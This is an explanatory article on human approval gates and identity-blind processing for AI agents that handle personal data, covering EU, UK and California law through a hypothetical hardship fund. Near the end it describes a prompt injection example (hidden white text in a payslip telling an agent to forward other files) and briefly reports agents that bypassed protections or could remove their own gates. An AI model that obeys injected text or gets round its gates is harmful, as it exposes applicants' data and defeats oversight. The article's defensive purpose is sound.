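# Human decision gates and identity-blind processing for AI agents that handle personal data

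## What are a human decision gate and identity-blind processing?

An AI agent is a language model that plans, calls outside software and reads the results in a loop until it finishes a task. Organisations now connect agents to mail, files and case records, which gives them access to personal data. A human decision gate is a point where the agent's workflow stops and cannot continue until an authorised person decides. Identity-blind processing withholds identifying details from the agent, the person who reviews its work, or both, unless the current step needs them.

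Both ideas predate AI. Finance departments have long required a second signature on large payments, and many universities mark exam scripts by candidate number. AI agents make both harder to arrange because they work faster than a person can follow, and they pick up personal data in more places than a clerk would.

### How an agent works, and where it meets personal data

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes an agent as a model that reasons about a goal, picks an action, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. An agent's action is usually a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as a database query, an email or a payment. The model writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model reads before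 its next step.

A user can give an AI agent a goal without specifying the steps in advance. *Minding Mindful Machines*, an issue brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum (Berrick, 2025), gives the example of a business that asks an agent to forecast six months of sales. The agent may decide that it needs two years of past figures and fetch them, and if the figures are missing or wrong, it may turn to other documents. This is convenient with sales figures, but an agent working with case records would be choosing whose records to open.

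In a hypothetical example, a local hardship fund gives small emergency grants to residents who cannot cover rent, heating or food. The fund uses an AI agent for ordinary office work. The agent reads each application, checks the supporting documents (payslips, bank statements, a tenancy agreement), recommends a grant or a refusal, writes the letter to the applicant and triggers the payment. A caseworker starts the agent, and a grants officer is responsible for the decisions.

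Personal data first reach this agent through the prompt, if the caseworker types the applicant's name. The files it retrieves hold far more. For example, a bank statement sent to prove a low income also shows payments to a pharmacy and a place of worship, and transfers to a relative. Lahjouji and Colaco note that files, unlike databases, usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent can read the whole of any file it can open. Tool results then add data that neither the caseworker nor the applicant supplied that day, such as a database record with three earlier applications attached.

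Some of this data remains after the task ends. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, distinguishes an agent's working memory, which it uses to do its tasks, from the logs that record how the system ran. Working memory can carry one applicant's details into another applicant's case unless the organisation separates that memory by case. If an organisation uses one language model for several jobs, the model's log collects prompts and outputs from all of them, so information about people with no connection to one another ends up in one place. Berrick adds that screenshots of a user's browser can reveal intimate details, and that routine records of what the agent did may count as personal data.

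Data also leave the agent, most obviously in the letter to the applicant. The AEPD treats every call to an internet service as a partial output too, one that the user may never see. If the fund's agent looks up a tenancy in an outside register, the register's operator learns that somebody is asking about the tenant. An organisation could enforce privacy in a chatbot by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that an agent has no such single checkpoint, because a filter on the letter can't catch a name sent out in a query ten steps earlier. They also observe that the more autonomy an agent has, the more data stores need protecting and the fewer of them the user can see.

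### What makes a gate a gate

A gate has to stop the agent until a person answers. If the payment goes out whether or not the grants officer answers, the fund has no gate, however many messages the officer receives. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, gives two examples. A person might let an agent make purchases up to a certain amount and require it to ask permission above that. An organisation might also make the agent ask before it opens certain personal information. A gate can therefore control what an agent reads as well as what it does. The report is not formal guidance, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

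Monitoring differs from a gate because the agent's action goes ahead unless someone intervenes. The ICO notes that many agents let people watch them work, for example as they move through a web browser, and that organisations can also review an agent's actions afterwards. A quick observer may catch a bad payment in time to stop it, and an auditor may find it the following week. The AEPD suggests automated alerts that hand control to a human operator when an agent behaves oddly. Such an alert creates a gate if the workflow halts until the operator decides.

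A notification with an undo button also lets the action happen first. That works for a document moved to the wrong folder, but not for a letter telling a landlord about a tenant's illness, because the disclosure can't be reversed. The actions that the AEPD classes as irreversible include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The hardship fund's agent does two of these on every successful application.

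A workflow that stops for a person to click a button can look like a human decision gate without being one. The reviewer may have no authority to refuse, may see the recommendation without the documents, or may have two hundred cases to clear in a morning. To judge whether human intervention is real, the AEPD would look at the reviewer's authority to change the outcome, their training, their independence from pressure and their diligence, and at whether they have the information, tools and time for each decision. Whether the intervention is real also matters legally, because the law puts special limits on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement.

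How often an agent should meet a gate depends on how much freedom its operator gives it. The AEPD sets out four degrees of autonomy, which would look like this at the hardship fund:

| Degree of autonomy | At the hardship fund | Is there a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes, the human operates | The agent drafts a recommendation; the officer writes the letter and makes the payment | None needed, since nothing happens until the officer acts |
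| The agent and the human collaborate | The agent checks payslips while the officer phones the landlord | Depends on who takes the final step |
| The agent operates, the human is consulted or approves | The agent prepares the letter and the payment, then turns to the officer | Yes if the officer must approve; no if the agent may proceed after asking |
| The agent operates, the human observes | The agent sends and pays while the officer watches a dashboard | No |

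The AEPD puts consultation and approval in the same degree. A decision gate has to separate them, because an agent that asks for an opinion and then carries on has not waited for a human decision. The AEPD also mentions a rival scheme with five levels, but the number of levels matters less than the fact that the degree is a design choice, which the organisation can make separately for each use of the agent. For example, the fund could let its agent sort incoming documents under observation alone and still require approval for every refusal.

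It also matters who the reviewer is, meaning the person who decides at the gate. The user gives the agent its task, and the data subject is the person the data are about. At the fund, the caseworker is the user, the applicant is a data subject and the grants officer is the reviewer. The paperwork brings in more data subjects, such as a partner whose wages appear on a joint statement. With a personal assistant, the user and the reviewer are often the same person, who connects an agent to their own mailbox and approves the replies it drafts. Everyone who has written to that mailbox is a data subject. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, that these correspondents probably do not know that an agent is in use or that it could read what they sent. A user who clicks "approve"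 is looking after their own interests, and nobody has consulted the correspondents.

### What identity-blind means

The phrase "identity-blind" has no settled legal or technical definition for AI agents, but other fields already use it. In a study of over a hundred organisations, Konrad and Linnehan (1995), in *Formalized HRM Structures*, contrasted identity-blind personnel practices with "identity-conscious" ones. Psychologists apply the phrase to beliefs. Leslie, Bono and colleagues (2020), in *On Melting Pots and Salad Bowls*, define identity-blind ideologies as those that treat demographic differences as unimportant and seek to minimise them. They distinguish three: ignoring the differences, treating groups equitably, and expecting minorities to adopt the majority's ways. When they pooled earlier studies, they found that belief in ignoring differences was associated with slightly less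 stereotyping (−0.19) and belief in assimilation with slightly more (0.17), while belief in equitable treatment showed no relation to it.

A label that covers three beliefs with three different results is a poor basis for designing a system. Identity-blind processing, as defined above, concerns which details reach the agent rather than attitudes. It is closer to anonymous job applications and to disclosing a file in stages.

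People hide identity to protect privacy, by limiting who learns whose data it is, and to keep judgements from depending on who someone is. A method can serve one purpose without serving the other. If the hardship fund replaces each applicant's name with a code and leaves the rest of the form unchanged, the code helps privacy by hiding whose application the agent is reading. But the form still shows the applicant's religion, which the agent could treat as a reason in its judgement.

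The reverse also happens. *APPA* (2026), a paper on controlling how information moves through agents, includes a test task called a "blind promotion review". The agent must score three candidates without including gender, ethnicity or age, and email the top two to a promotion board. The task aims for impartiality and gives the winners little privacy, because the board must know who they are to promote them. The task's wording also shows how easily an instruction can be mistaken for blindness. Telling an agent to leave out a candidate's age is weaker than removing the age before the agent reads the file, and only removal fits the definition.

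Which details to remove depends on the aim. A direct identifier, such as a name, an email address or a national insurance number, singles out a person by itself. Quasi-identifiers, such as birth year, postcode and occupation, may do so in combination. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that applied this distinction to online profiles. The researchers removed personal web addresses, social media handles and code repositories, which point straight to the owner. They kept institutions, demographics, interests and the names of people the owner knew, because they considered these too broad to identify the owner alone. These details could still identify the owner in combination, and the experiment then had an agent search the web and combine them.

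A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, religion or disability. Privacy work concentrates on identifiers and impartiality work on protected characteristics, but the categories overlap. A first name is a direct identifier that often reveals a person's sex and sometimes their ethnicity. A rare disability can act as a quasi-identifier in a small town. The hardship fund may also need to know about a disability if it explains why an applicant's heating costs are so high. The definition therefore depends on what the current step needs, rather than listing fields to delete.

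Removing identifiers can also be temporary or permanent. Pseudonymisation replaces them with codes that someone can reverse only with information kept separately. Anonymisation changes the data so that no one can reasonably link them to a person again. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, explains in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* that pseudonymisation weakens the link between the data and a person without trying to remove it completely, while truly anonymised data fall outside EU data protection law.

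The line between them has become less simple than those definitions suggest. The law firm William Fry describes a case in which the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, sent coded survey responses to the consultancy Deloitte but kept the identifying information. The EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymisation can, in some circumstances, prevent an outsider like Deloitte from identifying anyone. The EDPB followed this approach in draft guidelines of July 2026. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it.

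The hardship fund must be able to match each code to a name because it has to pay a real person, so its applications can be pseudonymous at most. The fund would keep the link between codes and people in an identity store, a separate record with its own access controls. It would disclose a name only through a reveal, a controlled and logged step later in the process. Because the fund holds that link, the coded applications remain personal data for the fund, and its duties to the applicants continue.

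### Why use both

When the ICO discusses how to limit an agent's access to personal information, it mentions asking a human for permission and masking the information close together. Pairing them makes sense because, if the fund relies on a gate alone, the agent has read the surname, the nationality and the whole bank statement before the officer sees anything. The officer can refuse to send the letter, but cannot easily tell what the agent would have recommended without those details, and copies of them may already be in logs and in the records of outside services.

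Identity-blind processing is also not enough on its own. An agent that receives only a code in place of an applicant's identity can still misread a payslip, refuse a family its rent money and send the letter before anyone has checked it. A human decision gate is needed to control what the agent does, because identity-blind processing only limits the information it has before a person has judged the case.

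## Which decisions about people does the law keep for a person?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and California limit how far an organisation may leave serious decisions about people to a machine. Few of their rules strictly require a human decision gate. An organisation can usually either give a person real authority over the decision before it takes effect, or let the agent decide and meet certain conditions, which often include human review if the data subject asks for it. Leaving the decision to the agent is harder in the EU than in the UK, and in both it is hardest when the data reveal someone's health, religion or ethnicity.

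### The test in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to such decisions.

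The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when an organisation makes a decision about a person solely by automated means and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The rest of the GDPR still applies when any of these conditions is missing.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. A letter refusing a grant plainly counts, but a decision can be made without one. If the hardship fund's agent closes an application because a payslip is missing and nobody reopens it, the applicant gets no money, so the agent has in effect refused them.

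A decision is still based "solely" on automated processing if a person only clicks a button to approve it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in February 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a housing benefit that the law provides. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The regulators look at whether the decision seriously affects a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something. Refusing rent money to a family facing eviction would qualify on any of these grounds.

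### A loan, a shortlist and a calendar

If a bank's agent reads an online loan application, checks the applicant's credit file and sends a refusal within a minute, the bank has made a decision that denies the applicant credit without any person taking part. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers. The bank therefore needs either a person in the decision or one of the article's exceptions.

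A job shortlist is easier to misjudge, because a human gate at the end of a workflow protects only the people whose cases reach it. An employer's agent ranks 400 applicants and passes the best twenty to a hiring manager, who reads all twenty files with care and interviews six people. A person decided those twenty cases, but the other 380 applicants received a solely automated rejection before anyone looked at their files. The employer may still believe that a person makes its hiring decisions.

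An agent that moves a colleague's call from Tuesday to Thursday also makes a decision without human involvement, but the effect is trivial, so Article 22 does not apply. Article 22 could apply to the same software if a benefits office let it book compulsory interviews and stop the payments of anyone who missed one, or if a hospital let it give away an operation slot. Because the answer depends on the effect on the person, an organisation can't decide once for all scheduling. An action outside Article 22 can still do harm that the article was not designed to prevent, such as putting the reason for a medical appointment in a shared calendar.

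### The exceptions and their price

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

Most of the argument is about the word "necessary". Regulators interpret it strictly in their guidelines, so an organisation must use a less intrusive method if one is equally effective. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need a fully automated sift to find the suitable candidates. An employer with 400 applications, or a bank whose loan officers have spare time, would find it harder to show that need.

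Under the GDPR, explicit consent to an automated decision must be freely given. A person who can't pay the rent has little real choice if they must tick a consent box before a hardship fund will consider them. The fund could offer a human decision, without delay or penalty, to anyone who declined the automated one, but it would then still need officers to make those decisions.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must give the data subject at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to put their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. These safeguards apply after the agent has decided. A gate requires a person to review the case before the decision takes effect, and if that review is proper, the decision is not solely automated. Human review on request leaves the decision automated and makes it lawful, provided that an exception applies.

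Review on request also depends on the data subject asking for it. An applicant who has just been refused may not know that software produced the refusal, and has to object through a process the organisation designed. When a payment can wait a day, a human decision gate protects the applicant better than review on request.

Article 22 is even stricter about special categories of data, the GDPR's term for data on health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the data subject has explicitly consented, or if the processing has a basis in law and is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The contract exception alone isn't enough. In both permitted cases, the organisation must also have suitable safeguards. The bank statements that the hardship fund's agent reads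 can bring such data into a decision even though the form has no questions about health or religion.

### When a recommendation is already the decision

Many organisations say that their agent only recommends and that a person decides. The Court of Justice examined a similar claim in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision about her, because it had only supplied the score and the lender had refused the loan.

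The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the lender, which would owe the applicant an explanation, usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

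The ruling most directly affects vendors of AI agents. If a company sells an agent that scores tenants, and landlords almost always follow the scores, the company may legally be the decision-maker, with all the duties that follow, even if the contract calls the product "decision support".

The hardship fund differs because it both runs the agent and employs the officer. SCHUFA concerned a score that one business passed to another, so it does not directly settle the fund's case, but its reasoning applies fairly easily. The Court looked to the step that actually determined the outcome rather than the formal last step. If the officer approves whatever the agent recommends, the recommendation determines the outcome, and the fund would have a weak argument that a human made the decision.

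The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement between an officer and an agent doesn't prove much by itself, because they will often agree about easy cases after both have examined them properly. An organisation would have a stronger case if it could show that the officer had opened the documents, had time to read them and sometimes decided differently.

### What the person can ask to have explained

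A person who faces a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a customer wanted to know why a mobile phone operator had refused her a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, automatically assessed her finances.

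The Court held that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the data subject's. A country can't make a general rule that trade secrets always outweigh the data subject's interests.

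The words "actually applied" should worry anyone who runs a language model, because the reasons an agent gives for refusing an application may not be the ones that produced the refusal. The agent can explain a refusal fluently, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. The fund would do better to record which documents the agent read and which rules it had to apply. It could also change one fact, such as the applicant's rent, and run the case again to see whether the recommendation changes. A single rerun would not establish much, because a language model may answer differently even when nothing in the case has changed.

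This right to an explanation applies to decisions that Article 22 covers. Adding a real human review therefore gives the applicant a better decision process but weakens their claim to know how the software worked. This is a good reason for the fund to give explanations whether or not Article 22 applies.

### The EU's proposed changes

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal.

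The Commission would replace the right at the opening of Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that an organisation may take such decisions only in the three permitted situations. It would also loosen the contract exception, so that a solely automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The safeguards of human intervention, a hearing and a challenge would remain.

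EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection has some force, since a right is easier to invoke than conditions on somebody else's conduct. But the Commission's text would still forbid decisions outside the three situations. The larger practical change is in the contract exception. A bank with staff who could assess loans currently has to explain why it needs a machine to do so alone. Under the Commission's text, having those staff would no longer count against the bank.

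Member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were more cautious about changing the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to remove those changes. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, again worded the article as a right and set out the safeguards and the special-category rule in full. But its preamble kept the Commission's point that an organisation is not barred from automating a decision about a contract just because a human could take it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive.

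The Council's draft would therefore keep the familiar form of Article 22 but accept the change that matters most to lenders and other businesses that contract with their customers. It would help the hardship fund less, because the fund gives grants and may have no contract with its applicants.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, four months after that draft, and the wording on automated decisions may have changed between the two. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament has many amendments to consider. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 to the package's GDPR and online privacy provisions in its *Ranking*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February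 2027. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still the law, and an organisation that designs its gates around the Commission's text would be relying on a rule that has not been adopted.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since relaxed this part. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

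The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. An agent's assessment of an applicant's reliability would be profiling, so an officer who relies on it needs stronger evidence that their own involvement was meaningful.

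The bigger change is that UK organisations no longer need to rely on the contract, legal authority or consent exceptions to automate an ordinary significant decision. They can generally use any lawful basis, such as their own legitimate interests, if they provide the safeguards. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. The Act excludes only the new basis of "recognised" legitimate interests, a list of interests that organisations can otherwise use without weighing them against those of the person concerned.

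For special-category data, the UK stayed close to the old rule. If a decision relies even partly on such data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent, unless there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

The hardship fund's agent could lawfully refuse a routine application on income alone, without an officer, if the fund provided the safeguards. An applicant who explains that a disability makes the flat expensive to heat has supplied health data, and the fund would probably need an officer to decide that case. The fund could also hide details that the agent doesn't need, such as the pharmacy payments on a bank statement, so that it doesn't trigger the stricter rule for health data by accident. It can't keep the disability out of the decision altogether, because the disability is the reason for the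 claim.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, noted in its January 2026 report on agents that an agent may infer special-category data and use them in a decision even when its task has nothing to do with them. The organisation has to assess that risk in advance. The ICO also noted that an agent takes many small steps and decisions, which can leave fewer opportunities for a person to intervene meaningfully and correct an error, though the organisation remains responsible.

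The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its findings in March. According to a summary on the legal directory Chambers, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, and with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Thirty employers are too few to estimate a national rate, and "probably" was the regulator's own judgement. But the finding fits the shortlist example, because a manager who interviews the finalists can sincerely believe that people do the hiring.

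According to Chambers, an employer can either accept that it is making automated decisions and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that a person plays a genuine part in each decision about each candidate. An employer is worst off if it pays for human review that is too superficial to count and omits the safeguards because it thinks the review is enough.

Detailed guidance is still developing. The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions in spring 2026, and promised in its report on agents that a code of practice on AI and automated decisions would set out what it expects of agents. In October it was still gathering evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence and questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and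 deployments. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications, assess individuals' creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

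A person who oversees such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

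None of this generally requires a gate. An overseer who can override a recommendation need not approve each one before it takes effect. An employer could satisfy much of Article 14 of the AI Act with good monitoring and a stop control, and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR. A hiring agent also stays within the AI Act when a person signs off every decision, because the Act's duties do not depend on the decision being solely automated.

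The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting documents. The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people. An agent that files an applicant's payslips by date might qualify, but one that reads them and comments on how dependable the applicant is would not.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus package included separate amendments to the AI Act, which have moved much faster than the GDPR proposals. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the delayed deadlines have been in force since July. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.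 The original start date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, so older compliance guides will give the wrong date.

### California's definition of human involvement

California's rules describe most precisely what a reviewer must do. The state's privacy regulator wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements on that technology.

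The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules would cover a loan refusal or a job shortlist, but not an ordinary calendar booking.

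For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. They must also analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The technology falls outside the rules if the reviewer meets all these requirements, but it is still covered if the reviewer has authority and sees only a score.

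A business without such a reviewer must give people notice before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and, in general, let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision. The opt-out also has exceptions for some hiring, admissions and work-allocation decisions. As in Europe, human review can come before or after the decision, but Californians can often refuse the automated process altogether.

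The California law applies to for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds, so it would not cover a charity like the hardship fund. Its definition is still a useful test for any organisation, because it depends on what the reviewer knew, examined and had the power to change, all of which an auditor can check.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | What the reviewer must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
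|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Consider the relevant data and change the outcome; under the contract and consent exceptions, reconsider on request | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| EU: Digital Omnibus changes to Article 22 | The same, with a wider contract exception in the Commission's text | The same | Proposal only; Council position agreed on 21 October 2026, Parliament's expected in February 2027 |
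| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Influence the decision before it takes effect, or reconsider it on request | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk AI system, whether or not a person takes the final decision | Understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | Adopted; applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
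| California: automated decision-making rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | In force since 1 January 2026; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

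## Which other actions on personal data should wait for a person?

Suppose the hardship fund's agent is emailing an applicant's bank statements to Sam, the grants officer, but picks the wrong Sam from the address book and sends them to the applicant's landlord. The agent has made no decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. But the landlord now knows about the applicant's debts and prescriptions, and no correction can change that. The AEPD gives email and file transfer as examples of automated actions that can fall outside Article 22 and still damage confidentiality. It expects organisations to address such actions when managing risks to people's rights.

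The organisation therefore has to choose most of these gates itself. An action should usually wait for a person if nobody can undo it, if it gives personal data to someone new, if it falls outside the agent's task, or if it legally binds someone. Many other actions can go ahead. If the fund's officers had to approve all of them, they would spend the day on trivial steps and have less time to notice the email to the landlord.

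### The AEPD's four grounds

The AEPD advises organisations to decide, while designing an agent, where it will need human approval. Its grounds for requiring approval are high impact, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

High-impact actions include editing sensitive data and anything that could create legal liability. If the fund's agent changes the disability entry on an applicant's record, later decisions will rely on the new entry, even though the edit itself doesn't refuse anyone a grant. Irreversible actions include permanent deletion. For example, the agent might delete a refused applicant's tenancy agreement a week before the applicant appeals.

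The AEPD's example of unusual behaviour is an agent that opens a database outside its scope of work. At the fund, an agent handling one heating claim might open the files of forty other tenants in the same building. It may have permission to read each file, so only the number is suspicious. This ground is the hardest to apply because somebody must first work out what behaviour is normal.

Users can add limits to suit their tolerance for risk. Someone who lets an agent manage their calendar might require it to ask before it tells anyone about a medical appointment. The AEPD describes these limits as additional to the organisation's own, so a user should not be able to switch off a gate that protects other people.

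Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), published similar advice in August. It asks organisations to keep a person in control of high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions, but does not mention limits set by the user. Its examples are sending personal data to third parties, permanently deleting the data and changing system configurations. An agent that can change its own access settings may be able to remove its gates, so the fund should put a gate on those settings even though they contain no personal data.

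The agreement between the two regulators is not independent confirmation. In a press release, *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), the PCPD said it had consulted a Chinese security standard and other jurisdictions' guidance on agents. Conventus Law lists publications on the subject from the previous twelve months by regulators in the UK, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, and by the EU's own data protection supervisor. The shared grounds are best read as a professional consensus about where harm is likely.

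### Sorting the agent's actions

For each action, an operator can let the agent proceed with an ordinary log entry, let it proceed and notify a person, or make it wait at a gate. Notification suits actions that stay inside the organisation and are easy to reverse. The table applies the regulators' grounds to eight common actions at the hardship fund, though another organisation could reasonably treat some of them differently.

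| Action | Proceed | Proceed and notify | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Documents in the current application | The same person's earlier applications | Another person's file |
| Inferring a sensitive trait | Never | Never | Before the agent records or uses the inference |
| Disclosing data | A standard receipt to the applicant's verified address | A routine case summary to the assigned officer | A new recipient, or a new kind of data for an existing one |
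| Combining datasets | Matching a payslip to its application | Linking two records of one applicant, if staff can separate them again | Matching applicants against an outside list |
| Correcting a record | Reformatting a phone number | Fixing a misspelt street name | Changing income, health details, or where letters and money go |
| Deleting | Temporary copies the agent made during the task | Moving a duplicate to a recoverable bin | Permanent deletion outside an approved schedule |
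| Consenting to terms | Never | Never | Always |
| Using stored credentials | The agent's own account, for its assigned case | A read-only search of an approved register | A person's own login, or any login used to pay or change data |

Reading generally carries less risk than acting. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a ten-point guide for the public, distinguishes reading from sending, changing and deleting, and advises people not to let an agent change or delete anything without their approval. But only a gate on reading can keep the agent from learning what a file contains, and the guide also advises people to make the agent ask before it opens information they consider delicate.

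Inference is the hardest action to gate because the agent makes no tool call that the software could stop. While checking an applicant's income, for example, the agent may infer from pharmacy payments and hospital parking charges that the applicant is seriously ill. The earliest practical gate is the point where the agent writes that inference into a record, a recommendation or a message. The officer may have no right to approve it even at that point. If the fund has no lawful reason to record the illness, it should block the entry outright.

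Combining datasets can create a problem even when each is harmless on its own. The PCPD warns of "function creep", in which an agent gathers data from several sources and the organisation ends up using them for something other than their original purpose. For example, a fund might use payslips that applicants sent to get help with heating to look for people who owe council tax. An officer reviewing a single case is badly placed to judge whether this is acceptable. The fund should decide once, with legal advice, whether it may match applicants' data with council tax records at all.

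Waiting for a person to approve each deletion can also do harm. An organisation that keeps personal data longer than it needs them breaks data protection law, and a queue of unapproved deletions would make the fund do this. The fund can avoid the queue by having a person approve a schedule for the agent to follow, such as deleting bank statements two years after a case closes. Deletions outside the schedule would still wait for approval.

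An agent should need a person's approval to use stored credentials, such as passwords kept from an earlier task, because they often give access to more than the task requires. The AEPD suggests that an agent ask for authorisation before it uses credentials from its memory in a critical step. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. For example, a caseworker's login might show every applicant in the borough when the task concerns only one of them.

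Standing permissions can let through actions that should wait for a person. On 27 October 2026 the AEPD advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). A user who clicks "always allow" for an email to their accountant may also have approved next year's email to the same accountant with a medical report attached. A safer standing approval would name the recipient, the kind of data and an end date.

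### The Rule of Two

The table assumes the agent is trying to do what the fund asked. An outsider can change that through prompt injection, which means hiding text in a document or message that the model follows as an instruction. For example, someone could send the fund a payslip with a line in white type telling the agent to forward other applicants' files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models and proposes a rule to limit the damage.

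Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- it processes untrusted input, such as email from strangers;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world without supervision.

The rule works because an attacker can steal data only if malicious text reaches the agent, the agent holds something worth stealing, and the agent can send it out. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. The AEPD recommends the same rule as a minimum and traces it to a 2021 security rule for web browsers.

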